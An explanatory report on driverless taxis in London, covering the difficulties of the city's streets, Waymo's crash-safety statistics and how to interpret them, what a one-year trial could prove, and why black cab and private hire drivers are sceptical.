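Wolmar calls the extreme version of this the "Holborn problem". Hundreds of people cross the roads outside Holborn Underground station all day. Human drivers often get through by rolling forward slowly until people make room, but a company may be reluctant to let its software do the same. Wolmar argues that a cautious car "will simply never get through", which is too strong because crowds thin out at night and traffic lights create some gaps. Pedestrians could also learn that a robotaxi always stops, and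 step out in front of it more readily. Wolmar expects some Londoners to stand in front of the cars as a prank.

### Cyclists and 20 mph limits

Victor Charoonsophonsak of Wayve said in *London's driverless revolution* that the city is complex because cyclists are all around the car while pedestrians cross. Cyclists pass queuing traffic on both sides, so a car turning left has to check for one coming up beside the kerb. They also swing out around potholes and opening car doors.

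Overtaking a cyclist is slow under the 20 mph limits that cover much of London. If a car at 20 mph has to gain 25 metres to safely pass a cyclist riding at 12 mph, the manoeuvre takes about seven seconds, and the car travels just over 60 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed covers the same distance, so the road ahead must be clear for about 125 metres. Many London streets don't have that much clear road between junctions, so the software often has to stay behind the bicycle.

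Low speed limits also make the task easier. According to the Highway Code, a typical car needs 12 metres to stop from 20 mph and 23 metres from 30 mph. At lower speeds, the software has more time to correct a bad prediction, and a collision is less likely to kill anyone. But the software has to detect where the limit changes, which can happen several times on one journey.

### Bus lanes, roundabouts and roadworks

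Some of London's bus lanes operate all day and others only at certain hours. The software has to read the hours from a small sign, or have them in a map, and check them against the current day and time. Avoiding every bus lane would be safe but slow, and a car may still need to cross one to turn left. A driverless car operating under an APS permit does not legally count as a taxi, so it presumably could not use bus lanes as freely as a black cab.

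At a roundabout, drivers give way to traffic from their right. The software must judge whether an approaching car will leave at the next exit or carry on round, and indicators are not always reliable. At a mini-roundabout, which may be only a painted circle, cars can also arrive at every entrance at once. Each driver then has somebody on the right, so under the rule all of them must wait.

Roadworks change streets that the software has already learned or mapped, so it has to follow the cones and temporary signals instead. In London, a car may meet several of these difficulties within a few hundred metres.

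### When two cars meet on a narrow street

A two-way street 7.5 metres wide with cars parked along both sides has about 3.5 metres left in the middle, since each row of parked cars takes up about two metres. A Ford Mustang Mach-E is roughly two metres wide with its mirrors, so one can get through but two cannot pass each other. The only place to pull in may be a gap outside somebody's driveway.

Two cars enter the street from opposite ends. Neither driver has a clear right to go first, because vehicles are parked on both sides. If vehicles were parked on only one side, the driver on that side should give way under the Highway Code.

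Human drivers usually settle who goes first before they meet. The eastbound driver, who is closer to the gap, slows early and pulls into it. The westbound driver takes this as an offer, comes through and raises a hand in thanks. If both hesitate, one may flash their headlights. Officially a flash means only "I am here", but many drivers use it to mean "you go", and a few use it to mean "I'm coming". Drivers also consider who has a queue behind them, who is driving a bus and who looks impatient.

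Two robotaxis could find this harder than a robotaxi and a human would. Each car can wait or go, which gives four possible results:

| | Westbound car waits | Westbound car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Eastbound car waits** | Nobody moves | Westbound car gets through |
| **Eastbound car goes** | Eastbound car gets through | The cars meet nose to nose |

The street clears only if one car goes and the other waits. Two cars running the same software will tend to make the same choice in similar situations, and cautious software will usually wait, because waiting does not cause a crash. After a few seconds, each car may respond to the other's stillness by moving forward, then detect the other moving and stop again. Neither car gets through, even though each decision is sensible by itself.

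Several things could break the deadlock:

- **A difference between the cars.** Software can look for the nearest gap and give way if its own car is closer to it. This works well if both cars apply the same rule.
- **Chance.** Suppose each car has a 50% chance of moving off in each round. The odds that exactly one of them moves are also 50%, so the chance that they are still stuck after four rounds is about 6%.
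- **Messages.** Two cars from one fleet could agree electronically which should go first. A Wayve car and a Waymo car would need a shared standard.
- **A person.** A safety driver can take over. In a driverless car, a remote worker could suggest that it back into the gap.

Once the cars are nose to nose, one of them has to reverse. If three vehicles have followed the eastbound car into the street, only the westbound car can reverse, and its software has to recognise this even though the car in front partly blocks its view. Software trained on human driving may learn to pull over early, which is better, if its training includes enough of these encounters.

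Robotaxis should rarely meet each other while London has only about a hundred of them, but the number of meetings would grow faster than the fleet. A hundred cars can form 4,950 different pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. If the cars kept to the same streets, a fleet ten times as large would produce roughly a hundred times as many meetings.

### The reported standoffs

The August standoff on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge seems to have been this kind of deadlock. It lasted until the safety drivers took over. Phil Farrelly, the black cab driver who described it to the New York Times, had turned into the traffic jam it caused, so he may not have seen how it began. His account doesn't include how long the cars were stuck or whether vehicles behind them had stopped them from reversing. Robotaxis could also compete with Farrelly for work, although he said the cars had left him less worried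 about his job.

Wolmar described a different kind of hesitation in October. While cycling, he overtook a robotaxi that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane, one-way road, apparently unable to tell whether a parking car was in its way. He doesn't name the company or say how long the robotaxi waited. A human driver would also wait for someone to finish parking, so the robotaxi was wrong only if it stayed after it had room to pass. Wolmar has long been sceptical of driverless cars and has written a book against them.

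The London Assembly Transport Committee also heard evidence of hesitant driving and of unexpected manoeuvres that created risk. Its chair, Caroline Russell, concluded that it was unclear how well the technology would work on London's roads.

### What people saw from inside the cars

Russell had a better experience as a passenger. Committee members took a short ride in Islington before opening their inquiry, and she called it smooth and "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *LONDON POLITICIANS TRIAL DRIVERLESS TAXIS IN ISLINGTON* (2026). This ride and those below were in Wayve cars with a person at the wheel.

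| Source | Route and conditions | What the observer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Autocar | North London, 40 minutes | A cautious right turn with the view blocked |
| Chan, February 2026 | A three-mile loop in north London | No problems, but one firm brake when a light changed |
| PHTM, June 2026 | Islington, 15 minutes | Kept to speed limits, left room for cyclists and watched for pedestrians |
| *London's driverless revolution* | London streets with a zebra crossing | Smooth cornering; overtook a bus while a cyclist approached |
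| The Irish Times, 1 September 2026 | Past Westminster Abbey and Parliament, through crossings and roadworks | The safety driver's hands stayed on his lap at each turn |
| Popa, September 2026 | A wet morning | The safety driver's hands hovered over the wheel |

The clearest description of the driving comes from the February ride. The car held 19 mph on an open stretch, just below the limit. When a traffic light changed as the car approached, it braked hard enough to jolt the passengers forward. Braking that hard may have been correct, depending on how close the car was to the stop line.

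Together the rides show that Wayve's software can handle ordinary London traffic, including some of its awkward features, but they give very little evidence of how often it fails. If a car ran into trouble once every three miles on average, more than a third of three-mile rides would still pass without a problem. At once a mile, about one ride in 20 would still be trouble-free. A driverless service would need to be thousands of times more reliable than that, and journalists can't ride for long enough to check whether Wayve's software is.

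The rides are also not a random sample. Wayve hosted several of them, and Kendall, its chief executive, was in the back seat for an interview on the September trip through Westminster. A company can choose a route where it has tested its software many times. The safety driver could also brake lightly to keep a mistake from becoming serious, and a passenger might not notice.

Reports from the street have the opposite bias, because people rarely write about a robotaxi that drives past normally. Suppose each of Waymo's 100 test cars drove 100 miles a day and got stuck once every 1,000 miles. Londoners would see ten stuck cars a day, even though each car would get stuck only about once every ten days. Two published accounts of hesitation therefore cannot show whether the problem is common.

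Figures showing how often safety drivers take over on each type of street would be much better evidence. The companies could also report how long their cars stand still when the way ahead is clear. None of them appears to have published such figures for London, and no independent tester appears to have tried the cars on a route they chose themselves.

### How London compares with San Francisco and Wuhan

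Waymo gained much of its experience in San Francisco. Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan, a large city in central China, in 2022, starting in an industrial development zone outside the old centre. Both cities have difficult streets, but the difficulties differ from London's.

| | London | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street plan | Irregular, with many narrow side streets | Mostly grids, some on steep hills | Broad main roads in newer districts, with tighter streets in older ones |
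| Side of the road | Left | Right | Right |
| Crossing away from a marked crossing | Lawful almost everywhere | Restricted, but police can fine people only if there is an immediate danger | Pedestrians must use a crossing where there is one |
| Common junctions without lights | Roundabouts and give-way lines | All-way stop signs | Varies by district |
| Two-wheeled traffic | Bicycles, rental e-bikes and delivery riders | Bicycles and scooters, in smaller numbers | Many electric scooters |

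Rules matter as much as crowding. At San Francisco's all-way stops, drivers normally go in the order they arrive, so software can tell when to go by counting the cars ahead. Narrow London streets have no such order. The two cities' laws on pedestrians differ less than London's taxi drivers suggest, because California limited fines for jaywalking in 2023. People in San Francisco also step into the road, and Waymo's cars have encountered them many times.

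Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times as much roadwork. He did not say how Wayve measured this. London has nearly 10 million people and San Francisco has fewer than a million, so if he was comparing totals, most of the gap would come from London's size. The difficulty for the software depends on how many people the car encounters per mile, which is probably also higher in London, but perhaps not ten times higher.

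London's cyclists may be less difficult for Baidu than for Waymo, because Baidu's cars already drive among electric scooters that weave through traffic in Wuhan. Baidu is also starting in Brent, where the suburban roads are easier to drive than the streets around Holborn or Tower Bridge.

### Does practice on hard streets transfer?

Wayve and Waymo argue that their software learns skills it can use anywhere. Kendall says Wayve's model has trained on millions of hours of driving around the world, and can therefore interpret places where it has never driven and make decisions there in real time. Waymo says 200 million miles on public roads, and billions more in simulation, have prepared its system for London's "unique streets".

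Some driving skills carry over from one city to another. A cyclist in London looks much like a cyclist in San Francisco, and the physics of braking is the same. Wayve's eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle also suggests that skills can carry over, though it does not show how well the car could handle an unfamiliar narrow street without help.

Wayve's smooth rides in London are weak evidence that its software can drive in new places, because the company has tested in central London since 2019. Waymo's trial is a better test of this, since its software had extensive experience elsewhere but very little in Britain when it arrived in April 2026. If Waymo's safety drivers have rarely had to step in since then, the company has a strong argument that its software can adapt to a new city, but it would need to publish the figures.

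Wolmar reports that ministers hope success in London will make any other European city easy, but he thinks robotaxis will prove unworkable on crowded streets in London, Rome, Brussels and Madrid. The hope is reasonable for skills such as judging whether a pedestrian will step into the road, but less convincing for local rules and habits. For example, London has no American school buses that other traffic must stop for, so driving there teaches the software nothing about them.

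A company could test its claim fairly cheaply by leaving one London borough out of its training data, sending its cars there with safety drivers, and comparing takeovers per mile with the rate in a similar borough included in the data. None of the three companies has published such a test.

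## Are the cars safer than human drivers, and would that hold in London?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer crashes that hurt people than average human drivers in the same American cities. The evidence for this is strong, although Waymo employees produced much of it. There isn't yet enough data to compare deaths, and the results may not apply to Wayve's or Baidu's software, or to London's streets. A year of supervised rides in 15 cars is far too little driving to settle these questions.

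### Waymo's record in America

Waymo keeps a public safety data page, which it updates as it reports new crashes to the American road safety regulator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

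The page compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
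| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The ranges are rough, and are calculated from the crash counts as if the figures for human drivers were exact. Even at the cautious end of each range, the reduction is large.

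Figures for single cities are less reliable. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. They would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

The method comes from papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), summarises two of them, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. Waymo had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo's mileage has grown almost fivefold since then and the results have changed little, so luck is an unlikely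 explanation.

### Who has checked the figures?

Waymo employees, including Trent Victor, who directs the company's safety research, co-wrote the journal papers. Peer reviewers checked the methods, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage to repeat the calculations. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analyzed the data for nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). His analysis supports Waymo's calculations, but he used Waymo's records, so it can't show whether they are complete.

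In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied by pointing to the data it publishes. Waymo has the stronger argument on crash counts, because American law obliges it to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, and the regulator can act if reports look inconsistent. Liu also wants controlled experiments that vary the weather and road conditions, which crash records can't provide.

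Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study of 3.8 million driverless miles, which found 76% fewer property damage claims than with human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern brakes and driver aids explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

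These were liability claims, which depend on who was to blame, whereas Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The two methods have different weaknesses but produce similar results. However, Swiss Re was not wholly independent, because three of the six people who wrote its first study also co-wrote Waymo's crash comparisons.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results agree with Kusano and colleagues' findings for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method needs no mileage figures and covers every company that reports driverless crashes in America, but it can't show that any company's cars crash less often overall than human drivers do.

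Kai Williams of the newsletter *Understanding AI* examined 45 serious crashes involving Waymo cars. Many were not Waymo's fault, and other drivers' mistakes were often the cause, according to a summary of his interview with Smart Driving Cars (2025).

### How can a comparison like this mislead?

In principle, comparing Waymo with human drivers requires only crash counts and miles driven for each, but it is difficult to make the two sets of figures comparable.

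Waymo compares its cars' crashes with human crashes in police records from the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This answers much of Liu's objection that Waymo's cars have mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on faster roads.

Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the traffic figures are annual averages. Human drivers crash more per mile late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars, as taxis probably do, the comparison understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers.

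Waymo must report even a scrape, but people often don't call the police after a crash. American officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

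A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles for both. Comparing Waymo's figure with national statistics on crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo's cars drive around half of their California miles empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that he would therefore expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. But airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%. Empty cars also can't explain the 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians.

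The average human driver is an easier standard to beat than the "careful and competent" driver of British law. Nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so there is no crash rate per mile to compare with the cars'. Cycling UK asks in *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* whether even the legal standard is too low.

The 271 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's system. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" and start the count again after a major update, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Victor replied that every major update goes through rigorous tests first. A full reset would discard useful evidence, because versions share most of what they have learned. A separate result for the latest year would help show how safe the recent versions are.

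None of these problems looks big enough to erase an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but they do make the exact percentage uncertain.

### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo's cars do not yet have a lower death rate than human drivers. When they had driven about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, neither directly Waymo's fault. From those figures, Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a death rate worse than the American average of one per 80 million miles.

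Raifman's calculation is correct but shows very little. At the average rate, 127 million miles would produce 1.6 deaths, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more almost half the time. The two rates also count deaths differently. If a Waymo car and another car collide and someone dies, Raifman counts the whole death against Waymo's miles, while the national figure spreads each death over the miles of all the vehicles involved.

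Raifman himself agrees that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear conclusion, and so do Koopman and Victor. Koopman estimates that it needs to drive around 2 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, it would reach that total in about eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software in its own simulator.

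### What about Wayve and Baidu?

Wayve has no driverless crash rate because its London service has always had a safety driver. Baidu runs driverless cars in China, but a comparison like Waymo's would need Baidu's crash and mileage data there, along with matching records for human drivers in the same cities.

Waymo's results don't show whether the other companies' cars are safe, because those cars have different sensors and software. Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), a computer-generated summary of the committee's hearing on 24 June, reports that Sarah Gates of Wayve cited the 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The software may have confused the two companies' similar names. If Gates did cite the figure, it is evidence that driverless cars can be safe, but not that Wayve's would be.

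### Failures that an average can hide

Some of the worst robotaxi failures have involved situations that most drivers would find simple. Liu estimates that about 95% of autonomous vehicles' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans. Waymo's cars have driven into flood water and through a police operation where officers had drawn their guns.

The most serious injury involved a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary that General Motors closed in December 2024. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi then moved about 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

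Waymo has had no incident as serious, but it recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and used its own model to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

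A Baidu robotaxi with a passenger on board fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China, in August 2025. The passenger was unhurt, so a count of injury crashes would not include the incident.

The school bus fault shows why regulators can't rely on crash rates alone. A car could pass hundreds of stopped buses before a child happened to be crossing, and until then the injury figures would look excellent. A software fault may also appear in every car in the fleet on the same day, whereas a human driver's dangerous habit affects only one car.

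Averages can also hide differences in risk among people outside the car. At the June hearing, some people worried that the software might detect children less reliably than adults, or some ethnic groups less reliably than others. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick said regulators knew about the issue and that training data had to represent the whole population, including different clothes and hairstyles. Waymo's pedestrian figures don't separate casualties by age or ethnicity, and seven injury crashes would be too few for a reliable comparison.

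### Tumlin's criticism and the companies' answer

The London Assembly Transport Committee cited evidence it took from Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, as a reason to doubt the operators' "bold safety claims". According to Wolmar, Tumlin said that congestion increased, much of it because overcautious cars stop in the road while their software works out what to do, and that there were many problems with emergency vehicles.

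The operators' main defence is the crash data. Ben Loewenstein of Waymo told the committee in June that the data had been peer reviewed and independently verified. He also argued that the cars remove human failings such as distraction and fatigue. The review and verification are a good answer to anyone who thinks Waymo has miscounted its crashes, but Tumlin's examples are mostly of harm that the crash data doesn't include.

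Waymo includes crashes in which someone drives into one of its stationary cars, but leaves out those in which nothing touches the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed. If a cyclist swerved around a stopped robotaxi and was hit by a van, the crash would not appear in the comparison. Police records leave out human-driven cars in the same position, so the method is even-handed, but it would miss a danger that robotaxis cause more often than human drivers do. Crash data also can't measure the harm caused by delaying an ambulance, so Tumlin is right that a low injury rate does not settle whether a service is safe for a city.

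Wolmar objects more generally that the companies define safety as avoiding collisions. He adds that passengers who switch from public transport to robotaxis will be at greater risk. Waymo argues that its cars prevent so many crashes that total traffic would have to grow by over 80% before crashes increased, but this depends on which journeys the robotaxis replace. A robotaxi with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than a human-driven car could drive about five and a half miles for every mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if its passenger would otherwise have taken the Tube, the robotaxi replaces no driving, and every mile adds a little risk.

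### Would the American results carry over to London?

The committee was not convinced that the cars would be safer than human drivers in London. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, thought Waymo's claim was valid for the places where it had collected its data, but pointed out in *Waymo cars coming to London* (2025) that San Francisco is not full of cyclists as London is. Cycling UK wants companies to show that their cars are safe in each new location before they carry the public there.

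Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about four in five of those killed or seriously injured on London's roads. In Waymo's American benchmark, only about one in five injury crashes injures someone in these groups. The two figures measure different degrees of injury, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap.

This difference alone does not weaken Waymo's case. Its cars had 88% fewer injury crashes with those three groups combined and 81% fewer other injury crashes. If four in five crashes involved the three groups, as in London, the overall reduction would rise slightly, to about 87%. Waymo's cars avoided 86% of injury crashes with cyclists, but they may not do as well in London, where there are many more cyclists, riding closer to the car and on both sides of it.

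Junctions are a bigger worry. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided in America were collisions between vehicles at junctions, where it had 15 instead of an expected 404. London's roundabouts and blocked views may make those collisions harder to avoid. If Waymo cut them by only 48%, its reduction for rear-end crashes, its overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 63%, which would still be a large benefit.

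The result also depends on how well Londoners drive. Across Waymo's American cities, its rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars therefore have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. British roads have about one death for every 200 million vehicle miles, compared with one for every 80 million in the United States, so a robotaxi could be much safer than the average American driver and still be no safer than the average British one.

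London's lower speed limits should reduce serious injuries from robotaxis, but they already reduce those from human drivers. None of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles was on the left-hand side of the road, so its software has far less often had to predict what other people will do there.

Quartz (2026) reported another reservation, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo has mapped the streets in London too, so this matters less for its cars there than for whether the results apply to Wayve, which doesn't use detailed maps.

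Waymo's cars would probably injure fewer people per mile in London than average drivers do, because the American reductions are large and appear in five quite different cities. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, and there is no comparable basis for predicting how Wayve's or Baidu's cars would perform.

### What could a year's trial prove?

TfL licensed up to 15 Wayve cars for a year. Waymo's American fleet gives an idea of how far they might travel. The London Assembly put that fleet at more than 3,000 cars. Together they drive 4 million miles a week, which is about 1,300 miles per car, or nearly 70,000 a year. Fifteen cars at that pace would drive about a million miles in a year. Half a million is more likely, because London traffic is slow and each car needs a safety driver for every shift, but a million makes the sums easier and probably overstates the trial's mileage.

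Crashes in London seriously injure roughly 3,700 people a year and kill about 100, while vehicles cover around 20 billion miles. That is about one serious injury every 5.4 million miles and one death every 200 million. At that rate, average London drivers would cover a million miles without seriously injuring anyone about 83% of the time, so a robotaxi fleet that did the same would not have shown that it was safer than they are.

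If a fleet drives *n* miles without a particular kind of event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". A fleet that averages *r* events per mile has a chance of about e^(−*rn*) of having none in *n* miles, and this chance falls to 5% when *rn* is almost exactly 3. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%.

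After a million miles with no deaths or serious injuries, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as three per million miles, which is 16 times the London average. The death rate could be as high as 600 times the average.

| | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|
| London average | 1 per 5.4 million miles | 1 per 200 million miles |
| Upper limit after a clean million miles | 1 per 333,000 miles | 1 per 333,000 miles |
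| Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse than average | 16 million | 600 million |
| Time needed with 15 cars | 16 years | 600 years |
| Time needed with 100 cars | Just over 2 years | Nearly 90 years |

These figures are rough because they count injured people rather than crashed vehicles, and combine buses, lorries and motorcycles with cars. Better data might double or halve them, but a one-year trial would still be too short to give an answer. The distances also assume a perfect record. With one serious injury, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the fleet would need to drive about 26 million miles.

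Minor injuries are common enough to be more useful. At the American benchmark of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would complete a million miles without one only about 2% of the time. A year without an injury crash would therefore be mildly good evidence that the cars are safer, provided that Londoners crash about as often as Americans and the cars cover a million miles. A single injury crash would make the result inconclusive.

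A single crash is weak evidence that the cars are unsafe. O'Malley reported that many people online took a June collision between a Waymo car and a motorbike on the Old Kent Road as conclusive proof that the technology was dangerous. But if human drivers drove 100 cars, each as far as Waymo drives one of its American cars, they would have about 26 injury crashes a year at the American benchmark rate, so we should expect a collision in a fleet of that size even with very good software.

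### Why supervised miles measure the car and driver together

The calculations so far have ignored the safety driver. Suppose Wayve's software would seriously injure someone once every 100,000 miles on its own, and the safety driver prevented 99 out of every 100 of those crashes. Together they would cause one serious injury every 10 million miles, which is better than the London average, and would have about a 90% chance of going a year without one. Without the safety driver, the same software would seriously injure people 54 times as often as the average London vehicle.

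The numbers are invented, and Wayve's software may be far better than in this example, but the crash record would look much the same either way.

Safety drivers can also distort the record in the other direction. A nervous driver may brake when the software would have handled the situation, and this counts as a takeover. A driver who has watched the car drive faultlessly for weeks may stop paying attention and fail to intervene when necessary.

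TfL and the national regulators would still learn more from takeovers than from crashes, because there are many more of them. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator without the driver's intervention and see whether the software would have hit anything. The result depends partly on how the simulated cyclist or van reacts, so somebody outside the company should check a sample. If safety drivers took over once every 1,000 miles, a million miles would give the assessors about 1,000 cases to study.

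## Why are London's taxi and private hire drivers sceptical?

Many black cab drivers doubt that robotaxis will work in London. Private hire drivers fear that robotaxis will succeed, and they have more to lose because they get their work from passengers who book through an app, which is how Wayve, Waymo and Baidu all want to sell rides. American experience suggests that private hire drivers are right to expect competition, but even a fleet as large as Waymo's in the United States could replace only a small fraction of London's drivers.

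### The two workforces

London had 15,938 licensed black cab drivers in early May 2026, according to TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026). TaxiPoint's *HUGE RISE* (2026) reported 111,263 licensed private hire drivers in late July, about seven for every black cab driver. The table also includes earlier numbers from TfL's *Licensing information* (2025) and a recent count of cabs from DM News' *London taxi driver numbers continue to fall* (2025).

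| | Black cab drivers | Black cabs | Private hire drivers | Private hire vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | 25,460 | 22,168 | 66,975 | 49,854 |
| 2016/17 | 24,487 | 21,300 | 117,712 | 87,409 |
| 2019/20 | 22,337 | 18,504 | 111,766 | 94,712 |
| 2022/23 | 18,297 | 15,130 | 101,535 | 89,709 |
| Latest | 15,938 (May 2026) | 14,028 (October 2025) | 111,263 (July 2026) | 93,884 (July 2026) |

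OnLondon's figure of about 130,000 minicabs is well above TfL's count of vehicles and close to the number of taxi and private hire drivers combined.

Uber opened in London in 2012. Over the next four years the number of private hire drivers rose by about three-quarters, but the number of black cab drivers fell by only 4%. Black cab drivers seem to have lost income before they left the trade. CBS News reports that their earnings dropped as Uber and similar companies took business from them.

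The steepest fall in black cab driver numbers came with the pandemic. TfL (2025) counted 22,409 drivers in March 2020 and 16,919 in January 2025, a drop of nearly a quarter, while private hire driver numbers fell by only 3%. Vehicle costs have also put pressure on the black cab trade. A new electric cab can cost more than £70,000, according to DM News' *The Knowledge vs. The Economy*, and TaxiPoint reports that the government has cut its grant towards buying one.

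Many cabbies are also nearing retirement age or past it. In January 2026, 59.2% of all cabbies (about 9,400) were 56 or over and only 64 drivers were aged 21 to 30, according to TfL figures in TaxiPoint. TfL issued eight new licences in the first week of May, and at that rate it would take more than 20 years to replace the older group. The black cab trade will therefore probably keep shrinking even if robotaxis fail.

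### What the Knowledge demands

The Knowledge, the test for London taxi drivers, reached its 160th year in 2025 (TfL, 2025). Candidates for an all-London licence learn 320 set routes within six miles of Charing Cross, along with nearby landmarks, and recite routes from memory in several oral exams. Drivers who want to work only in the suburbs learn a smaller area. More than 1,000 people are studying for the test, according to DM News.

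Private hire drivers don't take the Knowledge, though they must pass other tests, including one on safety, equality and regulations. Satellite navigation let Uber's drivers compete without years of study, so cabbies have already seen one technology reduce the value of their training.

Black cab drivers protested against Uber's arrival. In November 2016 they blocked a road in central London over how the authorities ran the capital's transport, according to a photo caption in Fortune. A later legal claim against Uber could bring London cabbies about $31,000 each, Fortune reported in 2024.

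### Do robotaxis solve a problem?

Steven McNamara of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association told Chan that self-driving taxis were "a solution looking for a problem". He doubted they would have any advantage on London's roads.

Some transport specialists have similar doubts. Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at TfL, told the London Assembly's Transport Committee that people ask so much about safety that they forget to ask whether the cars are useful, according to GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*. Unlike McNamara, he wants to find a use for the technology. He suggested that TfL identify where driverless vehicles could improve transport and hire operators to provide them, and gave Oslo as an example. Kevin Vincent, who directs a research centre on self-driving vehicles at Coventry University, told Chan that robotaxis could best fill gaps in public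 transport, such as in villages that have lost their buses; central London has few such gaps.

The companies mostly answer that people like having a choice. Alex Kendall of Wayve expects Londoners to "love" autonomous driving as an addition to the Tube, cycling and walking. The business group BusinessLDN (2026) argues that the technology would improve connectivity and productivity.

Waymo provides about 500,000 paid journeys a week in ten American cities, ten times as many as two years ago, according to TaxiPoint. McNamara is therefore wrong if he means that nobody wants robotaxis, but a service can be popular without easing a city's transport problems. Robotaxis would also solve a problem for the companies, which is the cost of paying drivers.

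### Can the cars cope, and can they help people?

Cabbies often point to particular streets where they expect driverless cars to get stuck. In King's Cross, drivers who know the area avoid Goods Way at peak times because pedestrians step on to its zebra crossings in a never-ending stream, according to Camden New Journal's *Driverless cars?*. A driverless car might get stuck there, but navigation software can learn from traffic data to take another road, as the cabbies do. Streets like Goods Way are more likely to slow robotaxis down than to keep them out of London.

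Frank O'Beirne, who has driven a black cab for 14 years, argues that robotaxis can't replace human help. He told Chan that he drove two blind passengers to Leicester Square, left his cab at a rank and walked them to their restaurant. It was underneath a casino, and he was sure they could not have found it alone. A driverless car could have given them spoken directions from the kerb but could not have walked them there.

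Vincent agrees that this kind of service will be hard to replace in the short term, and expects visitors to keep wanting a driver who knows the city. Black cabs also take wheelchairs, unlike the robotaxis on trial in London.

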